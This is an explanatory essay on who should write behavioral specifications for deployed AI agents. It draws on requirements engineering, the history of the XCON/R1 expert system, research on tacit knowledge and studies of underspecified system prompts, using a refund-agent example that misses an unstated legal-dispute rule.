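# Who should write the behavioral specifications for deployed AI agents, and what they need to know

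## What a behavioral specification is, who writes it and what knowledge goes into it

A behavioral specification for an AI agent is any text that sets out what the agent should and should not do. An agent here is a program in which a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, makes the decisions. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model picks an action toward some goal, a software tool carries it out, and the result feeds into the model's next choice. An agent is deployed once an organization has put it to real work, such as answering customers, matching invoices or changing the code of live software, where its mistakes have consequences for people.

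A behavioral specification may be a long public document, but many are modest, such as two lines that a support manager typed into a settings box.

Suppose an online shop that sells kitchen appliances uses an agent for its support chat. The agent can look up orders, read the notes on a customer's account and issue refunds. A product manager wrote the refund rule. If a customer reports a fault within 30 days of purchase and asks for 50 dollars or less, the agent must refund them at once, and it must pass everything else to a supervisor. A customer asks for 38 dollars back because the lid has come off a kettle bought nine days ago, and the agent pays. But the customer's account carries the note code B7. Billing staff enter that code when a customer is in a legal dispute with the shop, and they pay nothing on such an account until the shop's lawyers agree. Nobody outside billing knows what B7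 means, and no document explains it.

The payment was a mistake, even though the agent followed its rule exactly and the product manager had considered the rule and set a sensible limit on the shop's losses.

### The layers and their authors

The refund rule is only one of the texts that bear on the shop's agent, and different people write them.

| Layer | Usual author | What it might hold for the refund agent |
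|---|---|---|
| Model spec | The model developer | Do not deceive customers |
| System prompt | A vendor or the deployer | The 50-dollar rule |
| Instruction files and skills | The team that works with the agent | A procedure for returning faulty goods |
| Permissions in software | Engineers | The payment tool rejects any refund above 50 dollars |

The model developer is the company that trains the model. Its model spec, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution, describes in general terms how the model is meant to behave in every use, and ranks whose instructions prevail in a conflict. The developer also sets the defaults, meaning what the agent does when nobody has told it otherwise. Its staff don't know the kitchen shop exists, so they cannot write specifically for it.

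A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before every conversation or task. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) describes system prompts as directives that developers or deployers set and that take precedence over what the user types. The author may be a vendor, which supplies a model or a finished agent to another organization, whether or not it trained the model, or a deployer, which uses the agent with its own staff, customers or systems. The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and markets it or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The kitchen shop is a deployer. If it bought its agent ready-made,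 the vendor may have written part of the system prompt, and the shop may never have seen that part.

Leaked system prompts consist mostly of instructions about tools and procedures, though people tend to read them for a company's hidden values. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) sorted the contents of 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. For coding agents, the share for tools and procedures was more than 80%. Among lines with emphatic markers such as NEVER or MUST NOT, 639 dealt with tool use and 56 with harmful content. The percentages are rough because most of these prompts are leaks or reconstructions and the automatic sorter matched a reference label on only 35 of 48 test passages, but errors of that size probably wouldn't erase the tenfold gap between tools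 and safety. In the prompts that Anthropic publishes, about a third of the words concern safety. Leaked versions for the same models are more than six times as long, and the extra text is largely about tools.

A typical system prompt is closer to a configuration file than to a code of ethics, and writing one requires knowing how a particular kind of work is done. The people who write them tend to be the ones building the product. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) reports interviews with five practitioners working on projects such as banking chatbots and summaries of call-center conversations. Their listed roles are data scientist, software engineer, product manager and AI researcher. Five interviews are weak evidence, but the list includes no bankers or call-center agents.

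*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that a coding agent's system prompt cover the agent's role, the format of its replies, its tools, its permissions, when to read files or run tests, and when to stop. An engineer can supply all of these. The paper also advises keeping the prompt short, because the software resends it to the model with each request. This advice is reasonable, but it gives every author a constant reason to leave things out.

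An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, is a text file that a team keeps with its work for agents to read before they start. A skill is a packaged written procedure for one kind of task, which the agent loads when it needs it. Members of the team that uses the agent usually write both, so they are more likely to know how the work is really done, at least their own part of it.

Permissions in software differ from all of this because they work whether or not the model follows its instructions. A model can misread a prompt or a skill, but it cannot exceed a cap set in the payment software. Ge and colleagues discuss a similar mechanism, a checkpoint in front of the agent's tools that halts an action if a required detail is missing, if the software cannot verify the current situation, or if the action needs approval. Someone still has to decide which actions need approval, so Ge and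 colleagues separate deriving a requirement from enforcing one that someone has already supplied. They find that the methods for enforcement are much more developed. Even if the shop's engineers enforced the 50-dollar cap perfectly, the customer with the B7 account would still get 38 dollars.

The boundaries between layers are not fixed. *Arbiter* (2026) compares the vendors' own system prompts for three coding agents: 1,490 lines for Anthropic's Claude Code, 298 for OpenAI's Codex CLI and 245 for Google's Gemini CLI. The paper attributes the differences in length to different choices about what to put in the prompt rather than in tool definitions, training or program logic. A rule that is missing from one layer may therefore be in another, although the B7 rule is in none of them.

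### Why the refund rule fails

Software engineers knew this kind of failure long before language models. Requirements engineering, the part of their field that deals with finding out what a system must do, has a compact way to describe it. Pamela Zave recounts how she and Michael Jackson arrived at it through years of puzzling over basic questions, and how it matured in their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". In the course definitions that the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page takes from that paper, three kinds of statement matter:

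- A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world.
- A fact about the world, K, holds with or without the machine. (Zave and Jackson call this "domain knowledge", a phrase that more often has the narrower sense of what the practitioners of a field know.)
- A specification, S, describes behavior that someone can build into the machine directly.

The specification is adequate when

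S, K ⊢ R

The sign ⊢ means that R can be deduced from S and K. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) writes E, for "environment", instead of K, and stresses that the deduction may use no further knowledge of the world. Any other fact it needs belongs in K, and somebody has to find out whether that fact is true.

*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) illustrates the relation with an aircraft. Reverse thrust should be available only while the plane is moving on the runway (R). The software cannot sense a runway, so it enables reverse thrust when sensors on the wheels give off pulses (S). The link between the two is an assumption that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway (K). In September 1993, a Lufthansa flight touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer did not detect the landing, the pilot could not engage reverse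 thrust, and the plane overshot the runway, crashed and caught fire, killing two people. The false assumption about the wheels was one of several things that went wrong.

The shop's refund rule has the same form:

- R: The shop refunds small, justified complaints quickly, and pays nothing to a customer with whom it is in a legal dispute until its lawyers agree.
- S: If the customer reports a fault within 30 days and asks for 50 dollars or less, refund. Pass everything else to a supervisor.
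- K, as the product manager pictured it: Customers in a legal dispute with the shop deal with its lawyers and do not turn up in the support chat. Supervisors check for disputes before they pay.

If those assumptions were true, R would follow from S, which is why S looks complete to its author. The product manager probably never put the assumption about lawyers into words. It is false, because a customer who is suing over a 900-dollar oven may also own a kettle. Without that assumption, R no longer follows, and a reader can't tell this from the wording of S. A colleague could test the agent on a thousand ordinary refund requests and find no errors.

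Easterbrook would call those thousand tests verification, which means checking a system against what somebody has already stated. Validation means asking whether anyone has missed a requirement or a fact about the world, and people may disagree because the answer is a matter of judgment. Research on agents leans toward testing. Of the 355 papers that Ge and colleagues reviewed, 215 contribute to testing and assurance and 26 to requirements.

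Adding "Do not refund customers who are in a legal dispute with us" would also fail, because the agent cannot see a lawsuit. Jackson restricts a specification to what the machine and the world share, meaning events and states that the machine can register. Here, the only sign of the dispute that the agent can see is a two-character code. A workable rule would be "If the account carries note code B7, do not refund; pass the request to the legal department." Writing it requires knowing that billing staff enter B7 whenever a dispute begins and delete it when the dispute ends, and that the agent can read the field. A lawyer without this knowledge could supply the missing requirement and still write a useless rule. Even the workable rule will stop working if billing switches to a new code and nobody updates the rule.

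Jackson grants that any general statement about the world may have unlimited exceptions, so nobody can write down all of K. The practical task is to find the facts whose omission would cause problems. *Agentic Problem Frames* (Park, 2026) applies the relation to agents and notes that a language model is opaque and probabilistic, so an author cannot count on it to do what S prescribes. Park proposes supplying the relevant company knowledge when the agent does the task and checking the results afterwards.

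The way a specification reaches the agent has also changed, which may matter more. A specification used to go to a programmer, who turned it into code and could come back with questions. *4D-ARE* (2026) contrasts older methods, which assumed agents implemented as code, with today's agents, which are configured through prompts. The product manager's text now goes more or less straight to the model, without a programmer who might have asked what all those note codes were for.

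### Four kinds of knowledge an author may lack

**Domain knowledge** is what practitioners of a field know, such as medicine, employment law or car rental. In the shop, the lawyers know that a payment to an opponent can complicate a case, for instance when the other side presents it as an admission. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a survey of the research, concludes that checking whether requirements are consistent, complete and feasible depends heavily on domain knowledge. Much of this knowledge is in books, and language models are trained on many books, so the model may partly make up for an author who lacks it.

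**Documented company policy** may be unknown to both the product manager and the model. For example, the shop's legal department may have once circulated a memo that forbids payments to opponents without its consent. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026) measured how such gaps affect an agent's performance. In the experiment, an agent handled ten employee requests, four times each, for an invented company whose 11 purchasing rules were hidden in five realistic documents, alongside four irrelevant ones. With no access to the documents, the agent did the right thing in 30% of runs, whether it used GPT-4.1 or the more advanced Claude Sonnet 4.5. The more advanced model did better only when it had access to the rules. With ordinary document search, GPT-4.1 reached 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 80%. With a curated collection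 of single rules, each labeled with the situations it applies to, they reached 88% and 95%.

The test was small, with ten requests to a made-up company, and the researchers, who work at the software firm SAP Signavio, were testing their own design. Still, one failure is instructive. An employee asked for notebooks without naming a cost center, the internal account that a purchase is charged to. The finance policy required one for every purchase, but the search missed that policy because its text had nothing to do with notebooks, and the agent placed the request. A search that starts from a broken kettle lid would probably miss a memo about litigation for the same reason.

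**Tacit organizational knowledge** is what an organization's members know and act on but have not written down. The word "tacit" comes from Michael Polanyi, the physical chemist turned philosopher, whose book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His standard example is cycling. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the formula for staying upright, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Good cyclists cannot state this formula, and nobody learns to ride from it. Polanyi thought that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge. For example, someone who has memorized a driving manual still has to learn to drive.

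B7 is not tacit in that strong sense, since any billing clerk could explain it in ten seconds. It does fit the sociologist Harry Collins's broader definition, which also covers knowledge that people could explain but have not. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes how physicists in the West failed for about 20 years to reproduce a Moscow group's measurements of how long a sapphire crystal rings after being set vibrating. They succeeded in 1999, after members of the Moscow and Glasgow groups had spent several weeks, one at a time, in each other's laboratories. One obstacle Collins describes is "mismatched salience", in which the person who knows something does not realize that the other needs to be told, and the other does not know what to ask. The billing clerk and the product manager are in almost exactly this situation.

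In a later book, *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins separates what people could describe if someone made the effort from skills they cannot describe at all, like balancing on a bicycle. B7 involves the first kind, so a conversation would fix it if someone thought to have one. A clerk's sense of which angry customer is about to call a lawyer is closer to the second kind, and the most a specification writer can do is have the agent bring in the clerk.

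**Knowledge of how the model will read and act on the text** concerns the machine, so it is not part of K. For example, "50 dollars or less" could apply to each request or to each customer. A supervisor would be suspicious of someone who asks for 45 dollars on Monday and another 45 on Tuesday, but a model might not be. If the prompt mentions only "flagged accounts", the model may or may not count B7 as a flag. The author mostly finds out by trying. *LLARS* (2026) describes a platform where domain experts and developers write prompts together, used in research on online counselling. It reports from interviews with six of the experts that trying out prompts on a model gave them "a feeling for how to formulate the task". So people outside engineering can learn this with practice. Engineers often have the practice already, which may be one reason they so often do the writing.

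### What the question "who should write it" contains

The question of who should write a behavioral specification combines three questions: who has the knowledge, who has the authority, and who bears the consequences. In the kitchen shop, each of these is a different party.

Different people hold different parts of the knowledge a specification needs. A billing clerk can explain B7, a lawyer can explain why paying is risky, and someone with experience of the model can word the rule so that it works. None of them needs to write the whole text, and "writing" may be the wrong word for the clerk's part, since the clerk would contribute only one fact.

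Authority is divided differently. The product manager controls the prompt but has no say over payments to people who are suing the shop. If the clerk had access to the prompt, she could fix the error in a minute, but she would be deciding on her own that an automated system withholds money from certain customers. Kirchdorfer and colleagues suggest that each department own its rules, so that procurement might keep those for matching invoices and finance those for payments. They also suggest that permission to read a rule should not include permission to change it. This works inside one company, but if a vendor controls the system prompt, the shop's departments can agree on a rule and still be unable to add it.

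Park compares an agent without clear limits to a well-educated recruit whom nobody has briefed, and warns of a "responsibility gap" after an accident, when it is unclear whether the model reasoned badly or a manager failed to supply a rule. In the B7 case the missing rule is clearly to blame, but the lawyers have to deal with the payment, and neither they nor the customer had any part in writing the prompt. Once the shop adds the B7 rule, a person with a valid claim for 38 dollars will have to wait for the legal department because of a dispute over an oven.

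## XCON and the requirements experiments: getting rules from people who know the work

In the late 1970s, the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose from hundreds of components, so most systems it sold were one of a kind. Some orders lacked a necessary part, and others combined parts that would not work together. Employees called technical editors checked and corrected each order and drew up instructions for the assembly floor. They could not keep up, and Digital's several attempts to automate the task had failed.

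R1, which Digital later renamed XCON, finally did the job. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules meant to capture what a specialist knows. R1 had no language model, but its makers, like the author of a system prompt, had to write instructions for work that other people understood better than they did.

### An outsider writes the rules

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote R1's first rules. As he recounts in *The Formative Years* (1981), he spent several days at Digital in December 1978 learning the basics of configuration from Dick Caruso, an engineer who had already divided the job into subtasks. Caruso also gave him two configuration manuals. With these and an occasional phone call, McDermott wrote a prototype of about 250 rules that configured simple orders correctly. The prototype took about three months of one person's work.

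Each rule stated some conditions and an action. One rule applied when R1 had picked a module that connects terminals to the computer, and a rack of the right type had enough free slots for it. R1 then checked whether there was also panel space for the module. When two rules applied and one had all of the other's conditions plus more, the more specific rule took precedence, so McDermott could add an exception without rewriting the general rule. System prompts have no such mechanism, so if a prompt has a general refund rule at the top and an exception further down, the author depends on the model to work out how they fit together.

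McDermott guessed that the R1 prototype had about half the knowledge it needed. To find the rest, he had R1 configure more orders and showed the results to Digital's configuration experts. When an expert found a mistake, he and McDermott worked out in which situations R1's action was wrong and what it should have done. Each mistake usually led to several new rules, because it reminded the expert of related cases. By the end of September 1979, R1 had about 750 rules. McDermott was surprised that the special situations had taken twice as much knowledge as the basic job.

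He concluded that experts apparently reveal this kind of knowledge only when they see a program make mistakes for lack of it. This seems consistent with ordinary experience. People describing their job from memory give the main procedure, then remember an exception when they see a diagram that is wrong.

The experts were also poor judges of whether they had told McDermott everything relevant. For two of the subtasks, they "swore (falsely, it turned out)" that they had. He believed them and wrote those parts as fixed procedures in ordinary program code, which he and his colleagues later had to replace with about 25 rules.

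Some of the missing knowledge required no expertise. R1 needed eight to ten facts about each of 420 components, and no single source at Digital had them all. Collecting them took another three months of one person's work.

### Fifty orders, and then the factory

In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on the 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the results, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten concerned details that human configurers did not work out. The experts were extremely impressed and thought R1 would probably do better than people, because people's attention lapses.

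Digital began using R1 regularly in January 1980, and the results were much worse than in the test. From May to the end of the year, staff at the assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. An engineer sorted the reports into five roughly equal groups: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, order-entry errors, and misunderstandings by the person reporting the problem. Wrong or missing rules therefore account for about two-fifths of the reports, or roughly one order in six. Many people at Digital had expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon after the test. McDermott explains that R1 had so far processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. The test used fifty real orders and six expert reviewers, which would be respectable for an agent today, but its results were misleading.

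These errors did fairly little damage because a former technical editor, who became R1's "supervisor", checked its diagrams before technicians built anything from them. The kitchen shop's refund agent, by contrast, pays as soon as its rule is satisfied, so nobody would see a mistake until after the refund was paid.

When an order lacked a necessary part, R1 added it. This ability was one of the main reasons Digital had wanted the program, but in July 1980 a plant manager mentioned that it made R1 less useful, a complaint unrelated to incorrect configurations. About 20% of orders were incomplete. For these, the plant assembled what it could from the parts on the order while someone asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams didn't help with this because they included parts the customer hadn't ordered.

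In requirements engineering terms, R1's rule relied on a false assumption about the world, that a gap in an order is always an oversight. The six experts missed this because they were checking whether the configurations were correct, which they were. People working in the plant knew that some gaps were not oversights. McDermott describes the complaint as "something of a shock", but he and two others fixed the problem with less than a month's work in total. R1 then configured each incomplete order twice, once with the missing parts added and once leaving out whatever depended on them.

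The right length for some cables depends on the room where the computer will stand. R1 originally assumed an endlessly long room with all the cabinets in a straight line. Even the best technical editor at Digital could not have corrected this, because only the sales staff had information about the customer's site.

In 1980, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in a newer version of its programming language and reduced it to about 500 rules, partly by removing redundant ones. By December it had about 850. Most of the additions, about 250 rules, gave R1 new abilities that people had asked for, such as the second pass for incomplete orders, the floor plans, and special instructions for customers who bought many nearly identical systems. The other 100 or so filled gaps that the problem reports had revealed.

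### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

R1, also called XCON, kept growing. It had about 2,500 rules by the time Stephen Polit of Digital wrote *R1 And Beyond* (1984). *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that after seven years it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier.

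Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) report a similar figure in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, an AT&T paper on a configuration program for telephone equipment. They cite Digital's estimate that 40 to 50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. The estimate comes from Judith Bachant, who co-wrote the 1987 paper, so it isn't independent confirmation. But some of AT&T's own products changed at nearly the same rate, which supports the estimate. The people who maintained the program could not control when products changed, and a configurator that lagged behind the catalog could not produce valid orders for new products.

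People who built expert systems called their main difficulty the **knowledge acquisition bottleneck**. The reasoning software worked well enough, but getting knowledge out of specialists and into rules was slow. A new kind of worker, the knowledge engineer, interviewed the specialists and wrote the rules.

Wright and colleagues think the term is especially apt for configurators. Digital's product knowledge was too complex for one person to maintain, so its maintainers specialized in different areas. At AT&T, many rules about which parts went together followed from the physical structure of the product, but marketing had imposed others, and some existed to make a product easier to order or cheaper to manufacture. An engineer could not have worked out these other rules from the hardware alone.

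The bottleneck consists of finding out what the experts know and translating it into a form the machine can use. For R1, translation alone was a serious obstacle. Digital set up a group of 12 to take over from Carnegie Mellon, and the members who worked on the rules needed about three months each to become proficient in the programming language. Polit writes that the group needed about a year and a lot of help before it could maintain the system. Digital later created a training program for such staff, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

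Researchers also tried to do without the knowledge engineer. Birmingham and Klinker describe software tools with enough built-in knowledge of a field that an expert could build a set of rules alone. Ripple-down rules, another method, grew out of watching specialists at the Garvan Institute, a medical research center in Sydney. The specialists would give a conclusion about a case and, if asked, point to the features that justified it. Experts using the method do the same, and each answer becomes a rule, so they never have to describe the field as a whole. AT&T's approach was less ambitious. It used a language that its product experts could read with a little help, and when developers inspected the rules, a product expert typically sat in and often cleared up misunderstandings.

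Language models have removed most of the translation problem. The billing clerk at the kitchen shop could write "If the account carries note code B7, do not refund" in plain English, and an agent could follow it the same day. She would still need some sense of how the model responds to instructions, but she could learn that in much less than nine months. Somebody still has to find out that B7 matters, and that half of the bottleneck has not changed since 1979.

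The rate of change also affects who should write the rules. McDermott could write the first version as an outsider, but an outsider can't keep up with a dozen changes a day. If the facts behind a specification change that often, it needs an author close to the people who learn of the changes first. Most agents' instructions probably change more slowly than Digital's catalog did, but a deployer that hires a consultant to write a system prompt should still know who will revise it a year later.

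### What people leave out of interviews

Asking people what they know often fails to reveal it. *Unpacking tacit knowledge for requirements engineering*, a 2013 analysis by Gervasi, Gacitua and colleagues, helps explain why. People normally leave things unsaid in conversation, and this works well as long as they share an understanding of what they leave out. Two billing clerks can discuss a B7 account without mentioning lawyers. A product manager who joined them without sharing their understanding would be misled by the same conversation, perhaps without anyone noticing.

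Like Collins, the analysis separates what people can express from what they have expressed. McDermott's experts could describe the special cases behind those 500 extra rules, but they did so only after they saw R1's mistakes.

*Unknown knowns* (2011), a one-page paper, takes its title from a term for knowledge that a customer has but withholds from the analyst. It lists four ways this happens, each needing a different response.

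People may deliberately withhold knowledge to gain some advantage. Staff who suspect that an agent will replace them have a reason to do this, and better interview questions won't remove that reason. Digital made a former technical editor R1's supervisor, which may have helped, although McDermott does not discuss whether it did.

Someone else may unintentionally omit a fact because it does not seem valuable. The plant's staff probably saw asking customers about spare parts as routine. An interviewer can sometimes learn such facts by asking what happens before and after the task as well as during it.

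Others try to explain but can't put their knowledge into words. Concrete cases help them, because saying what is wrong with a particular diagram is easier than stating the general principle.

Finally, people may not realize that they have the knowledge. This seems to have been true of the experts who swore they had told McDermott everything. Asking them "Is there anything else?" would have been useless, because they would have sincerely answered no.

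Zappavigna (2007), in a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, disputes the premise that tacit knowledge cannot be put into words. Zappavigna argues that Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell rests on a weak model of language, and that people do express what they know, but unknowingly and in grammatical patterns that leave parts of it out. The thesis develops and pilots an interview method aimed at those patterns. Suppose the clerk says, "Those get held until legal's done." She leaves out which accounts she means, who holds them and how anyone can tell that the lawyers have finished. An interviewer who asked about each omission would end up with nearly the whole B7 rule, but only if the clerk mentioned the hold in the first place.

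### Whether the interviewer should know the domain

McDermott knew little about configuring Digital's machines when he began. Daniel Berry, a requirements researcher at the University of Waterloo, has argued since the 1990s that such ignorance can be an advantage. A start-up once asked him to help write the requirements for a piece of network equipment, and he protested that he knew almost nothing about networks. He was useful because he asked about things the engineers all took for granted, and their answers sometimes differed. Berry concluded that a requirements team needs domain experts, but also at least one intelligent person who is ignorant of the domain and not embarrassed to show it.

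The opposing view, that the interviewer should know the field, is just as plausible, because such an interviewer understands the answers, notices when something is missing and does not waste the expert's time. Three groups of researchers have tested parts of this disagreement.

Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2016) ran a controlled experiment with postgraduate students. Each student held an open interview with someone playing the customer and wrote up the findings immediately afterwards. The main experiment used problems from two domains, and a repetition with the same students used two more. The students knew the four domains to different degrees. Knowing the domain made them more effective, by a small but statistically significant amount. The choice of interviewee had a large effect, as did training in requirements work and interviewing experience.

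That result counts against a simple version of Berry's argument, because ignorance did not help the individual interviewer. But the benefit of domain knowledge was small, so the result doesn't support a rule that only insiders should write specifications either. The effect of the interviewee may matter more in practice, which suggests that a product manager with one free afternoon should spend some of it working out whom to ask, and perhaps ask two people. However, the subjects were students in a first meeting with a customer, and domain knowledge could matter more over the months of a real project.

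Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2014) compared interviews conducted by analysts with and without prior knowledge of the domain. They found that prior knowledge both helped and hindered analysts in communicating with the customer and understanding the customer's needs. Analysts who knew the field could speak the customer's language and direct the conversation, but they also risked relying on their own assumptions instead of listening. The study was exploratory, so it is better evidence that these effects exist than of how large they are.

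Niknafs and Berry (2017) tested the idea of mixed teams in two controlled experiments and an industrial case study. In the experiments, small teams brainstormed requirements for a word processor that handles scripts running in both directions, such as English with Hebrew or Arabic. Some teams had only members who knew the domain, some had only members who did not, and others were mixed. The results gave some support to the idea of mixed teams but were not conclusive, and members' educational background also had a significant effect. Another reason for caution is that one of the researchers was testing his own theory.

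These findings are compatible because Aranda, Dieste and Juristo studied people working alone, while Berry's claim is about teams that also have an expert. But brainstorming is a poor test of that claim. Thinking of more features for a word processor doesn't show that a team can get an expert to reveal an unstated assumption, so Berry's central claim remains plausible but largely untested.

R1 also suggests a limit to Berry's advice to use an intelligent outsider. McDermott was one, yet he accepted the experts' assurance that they had told him everything, and he didn't learn until 1980 how the plants dealt with incomplete orders. Outsiders ask about what they can see. A newcomer looking at the kitchen shop's account screen might well ask what B7 means, which colleagues who have seen the code for years no longer wonder about, but wouldn't think to ask about a phone call that happens in another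 building.

### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take a lot of staff time, and some researchers now want a language model to conduct them. A model could interview every clerk in a company and ask basic questions that a human interviewer might be embarrassed to ask. It also combines Berry's two types, because its training data includes a lot about billing in general but nothing about how that company does it.

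Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts*, designed an agent that interviews employees to find out what a table of company data means. The agent starts with the table's name, its column names and the company's official hierarchy. It tries to start with junior employees so as not to bother their superiors. After each answer, it updates its description of the table, scores the description from 0 to 10, lists the gaps and decides whether to continue with the same person. If an employee mentions a colleague who may know more, the agent moves that colleague to the top of its interview list.

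Under the scoring instructions, a description that covers nearly everything about the columns, including their meanings and data types, earns only a 5. To earn an 8, it must also include what the researchers count as tacit knowledge, such as which columns are useful for prediction and how they interact. Guesses lower the score, which is sensible because a model that has read about thousands of other companies could easily produce a plausible meaning for a column without asking anyone.

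The researchers tested the agent in 864 simulations, with language models also playing the employees. Before each run, knowledge spread through an invented company much as a disease spreads through a population. One employee began with every fact about the table, one for each column, and passed facts on to colleagues. Employees became less likely to share a fact as time passed, so the knowledge ended up scattered. The companies varied in size, number of levels in the hierarchy and how quickly sharing died down. The agent recovered all the facts in 94.9% of the simulations. It could do so even without reaching the specialist who began with them all, by combining what others had picked up.

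This is useful evidence about one part of elicitation, finding out who knows what. This is hard in large organizations, and a good human interviewer would follow recommendations as the agent did. But the simulation made facts hard to find by scattering them, whereas McDermott found the experts easily. His difficulty was that they did not think of the exceptions until R1 got something wrong.

The agent also started with a list of column names to ask about. That might be enough in the kitchen shop, where an agent that started from the billing database would find the field for note codes, ask what the codes mean and probably be told about B7 within a few conversations. The product manager could do the same with a printed list of codes and an hour in the billing office. This approach would have worked less well at Digital's plants, because no column in any table represented the practice of asking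 customers about spare parts.

The researchers could also calculate the 94.9% figure only because they had put every fact into the company themselves and could check whether any were missing. No real company has a complete list of such facts, so the agent would have to rely on its own score to decide when to stop. That score agreed closely with a separate critic's ratings in the simulations, but neither the agent nor the critic can detect that a practice is missing if nobody has mentioned it. The agent could therefore be confident and still miss something, as Digital's experts did.

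How much such interviews miss in a working company remains largely unknown. Field studies could measure this, for example by counting the rules that a company has to add in the first year after the interviews. Zuin and colleagues say they used simulations partly because real case studies are difficult to obtain. Ge and colleagues found a similar shortage in their survey of research on building agents, where controlled evaluations are common but evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation is more limited.

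In the meantime, most developers rely on correcting agents after they build them. Ge and colleagues examined public guidance from Anthropic, Microsoft and LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, and found that all three advise developers to choose a use case, build an agent for it and improve it through evaluation and feedback. The guidance includes less on how to turn a task's goals into the requirements of the people it affects. McDermott also built R1 first and improved it through feedback, but he showed its output to technical editors. Developers who judge an agent by its success rate, speed and cost may never show its decisions to the billing staff they affect.

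Feedback from users can partly make up for this. When Anthropic released a research agent, users reported that it missed information that was easy to find. The team could not tell whether the cause was bad queries, a poor choice of sources or tool failures until it began recording each of the agent's steps. Digital's report forms, and the engineer who sorted them, served much the same purpose. But both systems depended on someone noticing the mistake and having a reason to complain, and a customer who gets 38 dollars back in the middle of a lawsuit has no reason to.

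## System prompts: which requirements their authors leave out

When R1 lacked a rule for some situation, it got the order wrong. A language model often does the right thing without a rule, because its training covered many similar tasks. Someone writing a system prompt can therefore leave a lot out, but it is hard to know which omissions are safe.

*What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how models handle requirements that a prompt omits. The researchers call a prompt underspecified when its author leaves out an essential requirement, so that several inconsistent behaviors all fit the text.

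Their main example is a trip advisor. The prompt, which the researchers found online, tells the model to give personal recommendations, ask about interests and dietary restrictions, clarify ambiguous preferences, avoid handling bookings and be friendly. Suppose a user asks for a seven-day trip to China in July. An itinerary through Beijing, Xi'an and Shanghai fits the prompt even if it doesn't include a reminder to check the visa rules or a warning about the weather. Without the reminder, the user may book flights and find out at the airport that she needs a visa. A travel agent is unlikely to forget visas, but the prompt's author either forgot them or assumed that the model would bring them up.

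### Sixty requirements, half of them unstated

The experiment had three main tasks: giving travel advice, describing products for an online shop and explaining computer code. For each task, the researchers compiled 20 requirements. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, extracted about a third of them from prompts that Anthropic, Google and makers of custom chatbots had published. It suggested the rest by brainstorming what might go wrong and by looking for mistakes in the answers of three smaller models. The researchers then kept any requirement that at least one of three people assigned to the task thought important.

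Each test prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements. The first had numbers 1 to 10, the second had 2 to 11, and so on around the list. Each requirement was therefore in half of the prompts, which let the researchers compare answers with and without it stated. They checked the answers with short programs or a language model that followed a step-by-step plan. A person reviewed 1,095 of these verdicts and agreed with 95.6% of them on average.

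The researchers ran the prompts on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and on OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini. Leaving a requirement out reduced the share of answers that met it by 22.6 percentage points on average, and by 93.1 points in the worst case. But in 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement almost always, meaning in at least 98% of its answers. The rate depended heavily on the kind of requirement:

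| Kind of requirement | Met almost always when unstated |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Applies to every answer | 53.2% |
| Applies only under some condition | 22.9% |
| Taken from an existing prompt | 65.2% |
| Found by looking for mistakes | 21.5% |

Developers seem to use much of a prompt to ask for things the model would do anyway. They rarely write conditional requirements, such as a visa reminder that matters only for some trips. Three of the 21 requirements from existing prompts were conditional, compared with 21 of the other 39.

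Some of the gap comes from how the requirements were found. GPT-4o found some of them by looking for mistakes, so those were bound to be ones that models tend to miss, and many of the conditional requirements probably came from that source. However, accuracy was still lower on conditional requirements in a statistical analysis that controlled for the source.

The method also inflates the models' results, because the checker had to count a requirement as met whenever its condition did not apply. With about 100 test requests per task, a requirement relevant to only one of them could count as "met almost always" even if the model ignored it that one time. The true rate for conditional requirements may well be below 22.9%.

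Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with health advice and lesson planning, and added Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The pattern was similar, but the share of unstated requirements that models met almost always was only 25.1%.

### Conditions and the people who know them

An author who forgets to ask for a friendly tone will notice a curt reply in the first test, because tone applies to every answer. But to write a visa rule, the author has to know that some trips differ from others, what those trips require, and that the traveler may not know about it. People learn such things by doing the work or by dealing with the consequences of mistakes. The shop's missing B7 rule is the same kind of rule, and most of what McDermott had to add to R1 was similar.

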